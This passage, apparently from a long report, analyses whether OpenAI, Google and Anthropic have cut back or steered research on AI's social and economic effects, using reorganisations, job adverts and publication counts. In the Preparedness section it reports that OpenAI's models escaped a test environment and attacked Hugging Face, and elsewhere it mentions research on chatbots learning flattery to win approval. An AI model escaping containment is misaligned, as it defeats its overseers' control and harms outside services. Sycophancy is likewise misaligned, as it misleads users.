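OpenAI publishes much more about countries than about places within them. Signals ranks countries by messages per person and includes some data on the United States, and the India report ranks states by their use of OpenAI's coding tools. In the India report's foreword, Chatterji lists "surfacing geographic gaps" as one purpose of the project. But OpenAI doesn't mention any comparison of cities with the countryside in its descriptions of these releases, and that is the gap Sun's sources named.

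Saunders concluded that OpenAI had the data for such a comparison and chose not to publish it, but the location data may not have been precise enough. OpenAI estimates users' locations from their internet addresses, and warns that the estimates are approximate and may be wrong for people on mobile networks or on VPNs, which disguise a user's location. An internet address can usually place someone in Nigeria, but may not distinguish a village from the nearest city, especially if people in the village connect by mobile phone. An economist might have proposed the comparison and found that the data couldn't support it.

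OpenAI could overcome this difficulty. For the 2025 paper, it linked some users' messages to categories of education and occupation in a "data clean room", a secure system that lets researchers match two sets of records and see only aggregates. It could try the same with the type of district where users live, or survey a sample of them. Still, the missing comparison doesn't show that anyone suppressed it. Outsiders can't tell whether a manager stopped the study, the data proved inadequate, the work is still under way or nobody thought of it.

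OpenAI also presents its country data in a way that makes gaps harder to see. A rank doesn't show whether people in the 100th country send half as many messages as people in the 50th, or a twentieth as many. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists the ten countries that rose furthest in the ranking, including the Dominican Republic and Haiti, which each gained nine places. Other countries must have fallen, but the update doesn't list them.

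### Career advice

Neither Signals nor the 2025 paper shows how ChatGPT guides people's career decisions, because their categories are too broad. The most common topic, "Practical Guidance", covers tutoring, how-to advice and brainstorming. A teenager's question about whether to train as a nurse would probably fall into it, along with a request for a workout plan.

The paper does contain a measure of quality. OpenAI used an automated classifier to rate interactions by signs of satisfaction in the user's next message, and by July 2025 good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones. Messages asking for information or advice were rated higher than requests to produce something. OpenAI didn't disclose the classifier's instructions. An immediate reaction is also close to useless for judging career advice, because someone may be delighted to hear that a law degree suits them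 and find out five years later that firms have stopped hiring junior lawyers.

Researchers could easily do part of a proper study by asking ChatGPT the same question thousands of times, varying the user's name, age or home town, and comparing the careers it recommends. They wouldn't need private data, so a university could do this without OpenAI's help. Only OpenAI could find out what advice real users get, and even OpenAI would have to follow them for years to learn whether they took it and how they fared. Sun doesn't say whether OpenAI's researchers had in mind how the advice varies between users or how it affects their lives.

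### Long-run forecasting

OpenAI's leaders used to make long-run forecasts in public. Sun cites a 2021 blog post in which Altman predicted that within decades AI would be able to do almost any job, and that most people would be worse off unless public policy adapted. In 2023, OpenAI researchers co-wrote an influential paper on which work tasks language models could affect. Both were published before Lehane arrived.

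In *The AI jobs transition framework*, OpenAI's labour economist Alex Martin Richmond (2026) built on the 2023 paper by asking a series of questions about 921 American occupations. The first is whether AI can do much of the work. If it can, the next is whether employers will need fewer workers or lower prices will attract enough new customers to keep everyone busy. If employers will need fewer, the last is whether the work could go on with much less human involvement.

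By this estimate, 46% of jobs face less change in the short term and 12% could grow. Another 24% are in occupations that may shrink, although people are still needed for key tasks, and 18%, or about 27 million jobs, are at a "relatively higher" risk of automation in the short term. Richmond stresses that these categories are not forecasts of job losses.

The press focused on the 18%. Kollmeyer's MarketWatch article, *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*, reported that "just 18%" of jobs were at higher risk. It would also have been fair to the report to add the 24% and say that AI may reduce employment in occupations that account for 42% of American jobs.

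Richmond's framework mostly covers the near term. To estimate how customers would respond to lower prices, Richmond asked GPT-5.4, OpenAI's own model, how much more of each occupation's output people would buy over two to three years if it became 10% cheaper. Richmond describes the answers as rough. Richmond also warns that, in the long run, AI could make some work so cheap and abundant that demand can't keep up and employment falls even in occupations that had been growing. Richmond calls this potentially critical but doesn't estimate when it might happen, and writes that "our ability to forecast far into the future is limited".

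That is a respectable reason for stopping at three years. The framework hasn't matched the recent past very well. Between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.6 percentage points among people in the occupations that should change least, and by only 0.3 points in each of the other groups. An economist who can't yet find AI's effects in the unemployment figures may reasonably hesitate to predict them for 2045. But Altman talked about decades in 2021, when there was much less evidence, and OpenAI could publish scenarios without claiming to know which will come true.

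According to *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, an issue of Windfall Trust's newsletter on the economics of AI, Anthropic set out what the American government should do if unemployment stayed at around 5%, reached 10% or rose above its historical peaks. For the last case, it proposed new taxes to fund payments that come to resemble a universal basic income. This is contingency planning, and a forecast would also have to include the likelihood of each case.

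Some researchers have left OpenAI and taken their long-run work with them. The same newsletter describes a model that Tom Cunningham, formerly at OpenAI and now at METR, built with colleagues to test whether AI that speeds up AI research could set off self-sustaining acceleration. They found that the returns are still too low for that, though rising. Cunningham is now free to publish on this question, but to make the model more accurate, he and his colleagues have had to ask AI developers, including OpenAI, for data on computing and staff numbers.

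### Two statements of the agenda

OpenAI has described its economic research agenda at least twice, and the descriptions differ. The older one is a job advert, *Researcher, Economic Impacts*, which is still on the recruitment site of the investment firm Khosla Ventures. The advert is undated, but it places the job in the Policy Research team, so OpenAI probably wrote it before October 2024, when the economists moved to work under Chatterji. OpenAI could have written it before or after Lehane arrived, six months before that move, so it is limited evidence about his influence.

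The advert was for a researcher to take "a lead role in building forecasts" of how AI may affect the world. The researcher would also run experiments on job satisfaction, whether people's skills develop or waste away, and "the changing nature of human relationships". They would also study how the speed, order and pricing of OpenAI's releases could reduce the risk of greater inequality and concentrated power.

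OpenAI's economics team emphasises measurement in its 2026 post, *The “How” and “Why”*. The post lists AI's effects on jobs (including layoffs), how firms adopt AI, and "frontier questions" such as whether AI will speed up research and who will hold economic power. The team says it is small, can't answer everything and wants to avoid overclaiming.

Neither the older advert nor the 2026 post mentions the environment, gender, the urban-rural divide or career advice. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that these subjects were ever on OpenAI's official agenda, and their absence from the 2026 post doesn't show that OpenAI abandoned them. They may have been individual researchers' projects, which would fit Sun's description and would also make them easy to drop.

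Forecasting is the only disputed subject named in the advert. It is less prominent in the 2026 post, which refers to "realistic scenarios for expanded human agency". This is a change in emphasis, since a more recent OpenAI advert for an economist still lists forecasting and scenario modelling as desired skills.

The post also leaves out the question of how fast, in what order and at what price OpenAI should release its products. This may be the most important difference between the post and the job advert, although it isn't on Sun's list. Research on the pace of releases could lead to advice that OpenAI should slow down, whereas research on layoffs leads to advice for governments and workers. The omission doesn't prove that OpenAI dropped the question, because a job advert for one person and a team's blog post are different kinds of document, and OpenAI may have given the question to other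 staff. Anyone with access to the company could usefully ask who works on it now.

### Unfavourable results that developers did publish

OpenAI did study human relationships, another subject in the advert, but its safety researchers carried out the work. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the study to a voice mode that OpenAI demonstrated in May 2024, which was so humanlike that early testers told it they would miss it. That autumn, some of these researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily.

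A study of ChatGPT users, put online in March 2025, found that those who used it the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers had expected ChatGPT's voice to affect these outcomes, but it didn't. The study doesn't establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. The researchers published the finding even though it was unwelcome for OpenAI, which wants people to use its product.

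At that point Lehane had been at OpenAI for almost a year, and the company had no remedy. The researchers had suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions, but OpenAI began doing this only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. If Lehane's alleged rule about solutions had applied to the whole company, this study would probably have stayed private. Perhaps the rule covered only the economists, or came later, or the employee who described it was exaggerating. MIT's involvement may also have made the result harder to withhold.

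OpenAI published the findings but didn't necessarily act on them. According to three employees, some of their colleagues doubted that the study was large or rigorous enough, and the safety researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team for the reminder. Meta had also objected to the method of its Project Mercury study, but OpenAI let outsiders judge its study's weaknesses for themselves by publishing it.

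Six months later, Chatterji and colleagues published a more reassuring figure, that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection. At June 2025 volume, that is still about 50 million messages a day. Their sample excluded deleted conversations and users who gave their age as under 18. The figure is evidence against claims that companionship is the main use of chatbots, but it doesn't measure how the heaviest users are doing.

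Sun describes two unfavourable results that Anthropic published in January 2026. In one paper, its researchers found that a small but growing fraction of Claude users were handing their most personal and consequential decisions to the model, and often regretted it later. "You made me do stupid things," one of them told Claude. This paper is more relevant to the question of career advice than anything in Signals, because it covers what happened after a conversation that went well. If the researchers learned of the regret from later chats, as the quotation suggests, they would have missed people who regretted a decision and never came back, as well as those who were glad of it but didn't say so.

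The other paper reported an experiment in which junior software engineers who relied on AI coding agents did not finish their tasks much faster, and understood the work less well when the researchers quizzed them afterwards. A quiz soon after a task can't show whether the engineers would catch up within a year. But if the effect lasts, beginners who use AI will be slower to learn the skills they need to check its work.

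Saunders notes that Anthropic has built its brand partly on publishing bad news, so these papers may have harmed it less than they would have harmed OpenAI. This argument fits the study of personal decisions better than the experiment on engineers. Coding agents are among the products that bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, and a manager deciding whether to buy them for a team of trainees could take the experiment's result as a reason not to.

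## What changes to teams and reporting lines show

Changes to a company's teams can show who decides what research it releases. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI and Google both moved researchers who study AI's social effects into global affairs, the part of each company that lobbies governments. Anthropic instead put its researchers in this field in an institute with a different head from its policy team. Such moves are easier to confirm than a claim that a study was shelved, because they have a date and companies usually announce them to staff in writing.

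Reporting lines matter because a manager usually decides whom to hire, which projects get time and whether a draft is ready. The manager also writes performance reviews and hears research results early. If an economist found that ChatGPT does little for rural businesses, a head of research would probably ask whether the finding is correct and new. A head of lobbying might ask that too, but would also consider that a senator could quote it at a hearing. Economists who know what their manager is trying to achieve can guess which proposals will be welcome, without anyone having to forbid the others.

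There is still a case for putting economists under a policy chief. Governments are a main audience for research on jobs, and lobbyists know which decisions are coming up. A paper on retraining that reaches a minister before the budget may do more good than a better paper that only other economists read.

Companies reorganised such teams before the current dispute. In March 2023, Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. That November, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to generative AI. The table lists the main relevant changes since then.

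| When | Team | Type of research | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | Both | One team under Miles Brundage | Economists under the chief economist, other staff in various teams |
| By December 2025 | OpenAI's economists | Societal impact | Under the chief economist | Still under the chief economist, who now reports to global affairs |
| March 2026 | Three Anthropic teams, about 30 people | Both | Separate teams | Anthropic Institute |
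| July 2026 | OpenAI's Preparedness team | Safety | One team | Separate leaders for each risk; OpenAI denies disbanding the team |
| September 2026 | Google's AI responsibility team, about 90 people | Both | Google DeepMind | Global affairs |

### OpenAI's economists

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Brundage, left the company. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that the team's economists moved under Chatterji, the new chief economist, and that Brundage did not specify where the others went. OpenAI's spokesperson praised Brundage's plans but, in the remarks Meyer quotes, gave no reason for closing the team.

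Brundage's job had been shrinking for some time. He had once worked on safety testing methods and on national and international governance, but by the end he worked only on AGI. Some of his research on nearer-term policy had already gone to Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs, and to Anna Makanju, who had overseen OpenAI's early outreach to governments. Meyer speculated that losing the economists as well finally prompted him to leave, though Brundage didn't mention this in his post. Meyer also pointed out that early employees' roles often narrow as fast-growing technology companies bring in senior staff.

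Chatterji was well qualified to lead the economists, having been chief economist at the US Commerce Department and an adviser to the Obama and Biden White Houses. By December 2025, he reported to Lehane, according to WIRED. The economists still worked under Chatterji, so their daily work may have changed very little. But Lehane, the executive responsible for persuading governments, could now overrule Chatterji on what governments would learn about AI and jobs.

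The reporting line makes the insiders' story more plausible, because it would have given Lehane the authority to make the economists follow his alleged rule about solutions. It doesn't show that he used that authority, and global affairs did publish the unflattering figures on India's gender gap.

Executives can also put pressure on researchers who do not report to them. Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company. According to Meyer, Sam Altman, the chief executive, berated her for it, even though the board supervises the chief executive.

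### Google's responsibility team

Google has moved responsibility researchers into DeepMind and then out of it. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also said Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to its central Trust and Safety team.

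In August 2026 Google told staff that it would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team to global affairs. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal saw the internal email, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), the Shopifreaks newsletter's summary of her report. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the move to early September. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them better shape safety across its models and products.

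Staff told their managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. Perhaps it wanted to keep the team whole, which would fit its stated reason. But the refusals meant that some of the 90 went to global affairs against their wishes, and people in that position often look for other jobs.

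The staff's objection closely resembles Pichai's 2024 argument that such teams should be near the people who build the models. Google's newer reason could still be true, since a team that has to influence Search, Android and Gemini might well work better from the centre of the company. But if Google can give good reasons for both moves, its stated reasons are weak evidence of why it made either.

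The group does both safety and societal-impact research, although DIGITIMES calls it a safety team. Its safety work is testing whether Google's models could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and its societal-impact work is studying how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* lists access, independence and the ability to detect threats as the main worries about the move, but these don't apply equally to both kinds of work.

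The weapons testers need early access to unreleased models, so distance from the Gemini teams could hurt them most. The people who study chatbots' psychological effects mainly need usage data and willing participants, so they have more to fear from their new colleagues than from that distance. Legislators in several countries are considering rules on chatbots and children, and a study showing that Gemini makes some teenagers lonelier would be awkward for a department that has to argue about those rules.

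The responsibility team's move was also part of a much larger reorganisation. On 5 August, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced changes at DeepMind. A few days later, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that DeepMind engineers thought Google was absorbing the lab. Where Google put the team is more informative than the fact that it moved the team, because Google could have brought it closer to the rest of the company by putting it in Trust and Safety, as it did with other responsibility teams in 2024.

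### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team did safety research, assessing whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that the company described the change as streamlining before a public share sale.

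OpenAI then told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article, that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times had reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risks. Both accounts could describe the same arrangement, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

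The two sides mostly disagree about whether the people concerned still form a team, but it matters more whether anyone is still responsible for looking at all the risks together. Constantin thought no single team was, while OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain is. That responsibility can be lost when a company disperses societal-impact researchers, as OpenAI did with part of AGI Readiness. Each person may continue some of the old work, but nobody is responsible for noticing that a question has been left out.

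Anyone compiling a list of closed teams from the news should also look for later corrections. Dent (2026) covered the report for Engadget in *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process*, a day before OpenAI denied it. The Next Web later said it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. Preparedness also doesn't belong on a list of cuts to societal-impact research, because its staff didn't study jobs, inequality or the environment.

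### The Anthropic Institute and other new teams

In March 2026, Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, which combined two societal-impact teams, Economic Research and Societal Impacts, with the Frontier Red Team, which does safety research. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put the staff at about 30. That includes the red team, so fewer people than that were studying jobs and users.

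Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, heads the Institute and took the new title of Head of Public Benefit. Sarah Heck runs Public Policy, a separate team that Anthropic expanded at the same time. It promotes the company's positions on subjects such as export controls and protecting electricity customers from higher bills. On paper, then, an Anthropic economist who wants to study how data centres affect those bills doesn't report to the person who promotes the company's position on them.

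Clark isn't neutral either, since as a co-founder he presumably has a great deal of money at stake in the company. But he is also hard to overrule, which may protect an unwelcome study better than formal reporting lines could. When the Institute opened, Anthropic was suing 17 federal agencies over its classification as a supply chain risk, and Clark told The Verge that he had "no concerns" about research funding. Outsiders will learn more about how secure that funding is if Anthropic's income falls.

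The founding hires give some idea of who the results are meant for. Zoë Hitzig, formerly of OpenAI, joined to connect the economics research to model training. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, joined to study how very capable AI could change the economy. Matt Botvinick, formerly a research director at Google DeepMind, leads work on AI and the rule of law.

The teams have published a lot since the launch. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page lists a study from 18 March 2026 in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they use AI and what they fear from it. The researchers must have done most of this work before the Institute existed, so it is poor evidence of what the reorganisation achieved.

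The economic scenarios are better evidence, because Korinek is the first author of the technical report behind them. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models the United States in 2030. If AI at most roughly doubles the normal rate of growth, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages are flat or rise, depending on the industry. If growth is faster than anything in economic history, society becomes far richer, but wages and job prospects get worse for knowledge workers, who are presumably a large share of Claude's users. Readers can also enter their own assumptions about AI and see the resulting economy. Scenarios for 2030 aren't very long-run, but OpenAI's jobs framework looks only two to three years ahead.

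In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It found that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring as staff used more AI agents, which do tasks with little supervision. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and relatively less on technical expertise.

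Many companies would rather not publicise a fall in the share of junior hires. But the evidence comes from only one company, and the number of junior hires may have risen even as their share fell. Wilmers and colleagues also found that employees produced more code and closed more sales as they adopted the tools, a finding Anthropic can use to sell the tools.

On the same day, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reported that most of Anthropic's staff think AI could do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with only 5% of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their job also expected higher unemployment.

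These results are alarming, but they fit what Anthropic already says. When it launched the Institute, it predicted that extremely powerful AI would arrive far sooner than many people think. A finding that AI changes very little might be more awkward for the company. Anthropic did publish a result of this kind in January 2026, when its researchers found that engineers, most of them junior, weren't much faster at a coding task with an AI assistant. The Institute opened two months later, so that publication wasn't due to the new structure. If the Institute keeps publishing such results, that could just as easily reflect a habit the teams already had.

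A product change that Anthropic made because of its economists' research would be better evidence of influence. Peter McCrory, its chief economist, hopes to weigh the public costs of the company's decisions against its commercial interests, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). His team is exploring whether Anthropic can steer AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them, though he said he didn't know whether it could. The company also publishes and funds research through its economics team, according to Anthropic's *Economics* page. In June 2026 it promised $200 million for research on AI's economic impact, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026).

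OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also developed their research on the economy and society. OpenAI says its economics team has grown under Chatterji. At DeepMind, the political philosopher Iason Gabriel leads research on how AGI would affect the economy, politics and social relations, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026).

Gabriel's earlier work shows that researchers who are close to the people who build models can influence how those models are trained. He argued that a chatbot trained to win users' approval will learn that flattery is the most efficient way to get it, and Huxiu reports that this research has influenced how Google trains Gemini. Huxiu's article appeared in July 2026, a month before Google announced the responsibility team's move, so it doesn't show whether DeepMind's researchers have kept that influence.

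### Was societal-impact research singled out?

Researchers in other fields at OpenAI have also complained of neglect. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing ten current and former employees, that the company was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT (also published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*). Researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits, and several people said that those who didn't work on language models were often refused credits or given too few to test their ideas.

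The shortage also affected teams whose work had nothing to do with jobs or inequality. Those working on Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images, felt they had too few resources. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on models' reasoning, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it had already learned. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders turned down his requests for computing power and staff. He left in January 2026. Others familiar with the dispute said the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with his scientific approach, which is an ordinary reason to refuse a project.

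Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said long-term research still received most of the company's computing power and investment, and included hundreds of projects with horizons beyond any single product. Long-term research could still receive most of these resources even if its share had fallen, for example from 80% to 60%. Chen also described the research roadmap as leading towards an automated researcher. A company could use most of its computing power for that goal and none for studying the effects of AI on employment.

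The Financial Times listed the economist Tom Cunningham among those who had left OpenAI over the shift to ChatGPT, but the evidence does not fit well with the economists being just one of many groups that lost resources to it. Their research depends more on usage data and permission to publish than on large amounts of computing power, and OpenAI says it expanded their team while others were going short. Even in the newspaper's account, Cunningham's complaint was about advocacy. A shortage of resources should also hold back flattering and unflattering studies alike, whereas WIRED's sources said that OpenAI preferred the flattering ones.

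Andrea Vallone's departure is harder to classify. She led research on how OpenAI's models should behave, and joined Anthropic in January 2026. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. This job combined safety research with concern for users' wellbeing. "Impossible" might mean that she had too few staff, that the product team wanted people to keep coming back, or that nobody knows how to solve the problem.

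OpenAI probably neglected several kinds of research for commercial reasons but gave economic research more staff and a boss with more political responsibilities. This is consistent with both the company's claim that it has expanded economic research and the economists' complaint that the work became less free.

Google DeepMind has also restricted many kinds of research. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that it had tightened its review of papers and could delay "strategic" ones on generative AI by six months. The main aim was to stop rivals from copying its methods, so the change would have affected engineers more than people studying inequality. But researchers also said that DeepMind had become more reluctant to publish papers that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. The alleged motive is the same as at OpenAI, although comparing models isn't societal-impact research.

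A rule that applies to every paper can do more harm in some fields than in others. A new training method will usually still be useful after a six-month delay, but an estimate of how many teenagers turn to a chatbot for comfort may be out of date, and a legislature may already have voted on the issue.

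## What counts of published papers show

If developers have cut back their societal-impact research, they should eventually publish fewer papers on it. Several groups of researchers have counted AI papers by subject, and one compared the leading companies with universities up to March 2025. The companies devoted a somewhat larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did, but wrote little about what happens once people use their products. None of these counts shows whether societal-impact research has declined since 2024, because they stop too early, combine the companies' papers, or use categories too broad to pick out research on jobs or energy.

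### How a count works

Publication databases are the easiest source of papers to count, but their coverage of AI is patchy because researchers present much of their best work at conferences. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) studied how often companies and universities write papers together. The usual databases omitted papers from two leading conferences or recorded them inaccurately, so the researchers downloaded 20,549 papers from the conferences' own websites and used software to extract the authors' employers from the PDFs.

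Someone then has to identify those employers. The software returned more than 25,000 different descriptions, because authors name the same department in different ways and sometimes add its street address. A second program matched most of them to a public register of research organisations, but the researchers still spent about 35 hours checking 1,842 difficult cases by hand. Deciding which labs to count together also takes judgment. Yamauchi and Katsurai's ranking treats Microsoft Research and its Asian laboratory as separate institutions, whereas Strauss and colleagues combined Google and DeepMind. Google merged another of its AI labs into DeepMind in 2023, so a count that tracked only the name "DeepMind" would have jumped even if the two labs had published no more papers than before.

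The next step is to pick out the papers on the subject. Keywords alone work badly, because "alignment" can mean lining up two images and "bias" can be a statistical term. Most recent counts therefore use a language model to categorise each paper from its title and abstract.

Finally, the researchers must decide who gets credit for a joint paper. Fractional counting gives each institution its share of the authors:

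> An institution's credit = its authors on a paper ÷ all authors on that paper, summed over all papers

If authors share credit for a paper equally, a four-author paper with one author from OpenAI gives OpenAI 0.25 of a paper. A second paper written only by OpenAI staff would bring the company's total to 1.25. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) has nine authors, five from Microsoft Research, three from Carnegie Mellon University and one from the University of California, Los Angeles, so the institutions get 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11 of a paper. Crediting each institution with a whole paper would count the article three times.

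Fractional counting gives companies less credit for research when they share their data and write papers with outside researchers. If OpenAI gave its usage data to nine university researchers and one employee joined them as an author, OpenAI would get credit for a tenth of a paper. A company that moved its research from in-house reports to partnerships like this would seem to be cutting back, although the public might learn just as much and have better reason to believe the findings.

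### Companies compared with universities

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). Most came from the OpenAlex database. The researchers added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, partly by reusing a dataset from *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). They left out product announcements and system cards.

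They then looked for papers on "safety and reliability". Only about half of the papers contained a word from their list, which included "safety", "privacy", "bias" and "evaluation". One of OpenAI's models read those papers and rejected about two thirds of them, which left 1,178. The model put each of these into exactly one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- post-deployment risks and model traits
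- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

After fractional counting, the companies had 1,527 generative-AI papers, of which 255, or 17%, were about safety and reliability. The universities had 438 out of 3,578, or 12%. The "All Generative AI" row in the study's appendix lists only 1,272 corporate and 3,140 academic papers because it leaves out the safety papers. Dividing by those numbers wrongly gives shares of 20% and 14%. Adding the safety papers back gives the totals the researchers report elsewhere.

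So the companies published relatively more of this research than the universities did. But most of the corporate papers, 969 of 1,527, came from Google DeepMind. Microsoft had 369, Meta and OpenAI 64 each, and Anthropic 62. OpenAI's papers over the five years make up about 4% of the corporate total, so it could have stopped all its research on safety and reliability and hardly changed the 17%.

OpenAI published few papers, but other researchers cited them 278 times each on average, compared with 22 times for the universities' papers. Google DeepMind's papers had more citations than those of the four most-cited universities combined. If companies neglect a subject, the field loses some of its most influential potential contributors.

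Within safety and reliability, the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and their work in both areas accelerated. They gave little attention to policy and governance or to post-deployment risks, the category that covers products' effects on society. Ethics and bias research was far more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues conclude that corporate attention to bias has waned, but they describe policy and post-deployment risks as consistently low priorities for companies since 2020. This suggests that companies have long neglected those two subjects rather than recently retreated from them.

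The neglect extends beyond these five companies. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed et al., 2024) found that most AI firms did little or no research on responsible AI, and that the research they did covered a narrow range of topics. Many firms therefore had little of this research to cut.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative-AI papers for words associated with risky uses and effects of AI. They found 67 corporate papers (4%) and 217 academic ones (6%). The table gives the results by topic, after fractional counting. The last column shows the share of each topic's papers that also counted as safety and reliability research.

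| Topic | Universities | Companies | Safety and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Influence on users' behaviour | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

The companies wrote nearly as many papers on accuracy as the universities, although they published fewer than half as many papers overall. Accuracy includes hallucinations (false statements that models make with apparent confidence), which annoy paying customers. The universities published more than six times as many papers as the companies on misinformation, which often harms people who never bought the product. This pattern fits commercial focus better than a general reluctance to discuss faults.

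The search is a crude measure of research on harm, though. Fewer than one in five of the finance papers were about safety or reliability, and many of the rest may just describe a model that reads company accounts well. The search could also miss relevant work, because its words for influence on behaviour include "addictive", "persuasive" and "sycophancy" but not "lonely" or "dependence". Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, but a search like this would miss OpenAI's study with MIT of heavy ChatGPT users unless the abstract contained one of the listed words.

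The eight categories have a similar problem. The researchers had two AI models re-examine the testing and evaluation papers, and between 15% and 35% dealt substantially with AI systems in use. Both the companies and the universities therefore did more research on deployed systems than the post-deployment category includes.

### Changes over time

Strauss and colleagues found signs that the number of generative-AI papers on all subjects fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. That fits reports that DeepMind had tightened its review of papers to keep its methods from rivals. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington, and the universities had no such reason to hold papers back. A fall at three large universities during an AI boom suggests that the data were incomplete. Databases often take months to add papers, and the team collected its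 data soon after the end of 2024.

Counts of the whole field don't show a decline in societal research either. Markus and colleagues examined about 102,000 papers posted to the computing sections of the preprint site arXiv between 2014 and 2024. About 12% had a main research question about society, and the share went up and down without a clear trend.

The makeup of the teams doing this research did change. Teams made up entirely of computer scientists and engineers produced 49% of the societal content in 2014 and 71% in 2024. The share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists or doctors, fell from 26% to 4%. Computer scientists can measure bias in a model's answers well, but few are trained to work out whether a fall in hiring was due to AI or to interest rates. The fall to 4% is probably exaggerated, however, because economists and sociologists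 often publish in places this count didn't cover.

The most recent large count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), covers 69,290 papers up to the end of 2025 from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva and Oduro mainly wanted to find out whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people, and they found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named a Black community. To do this, they had to separate safety research from ethics research, which they defined as work on the harm AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unfair burdens.

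Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. Ethics research, which covers social harm, grew from 318 papers to 1,213, but its share stayed at roughly 5% to 7% because the whole field was growing fast. By 2025, safety papers slightly outnumbered ethics papers.

Even with safety papers excluded, the field published more on social harm in 2025 than in 2020. But two other findings give some support to critics who think safety has crowded out social questions. Ethics papers fell as a share of papers at the technical conferences, to 4.2% in 2025, and only 11% of safety papers mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The second finding is a good reason not to count safety papers as societal research, as Markus and colleagues did.

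Deng and colleagues instead counted studies in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or observed people who do responsible-AI work in companies. They found two from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Practitioners described work that had become more professional and routine, but many still lacked training and support from their organisations. Only about 20% of the 161 studies had an author from industry. The growth shows that academics have become more interested in studying companies, which could happen even while companies cut their own research.

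### What the databases miss

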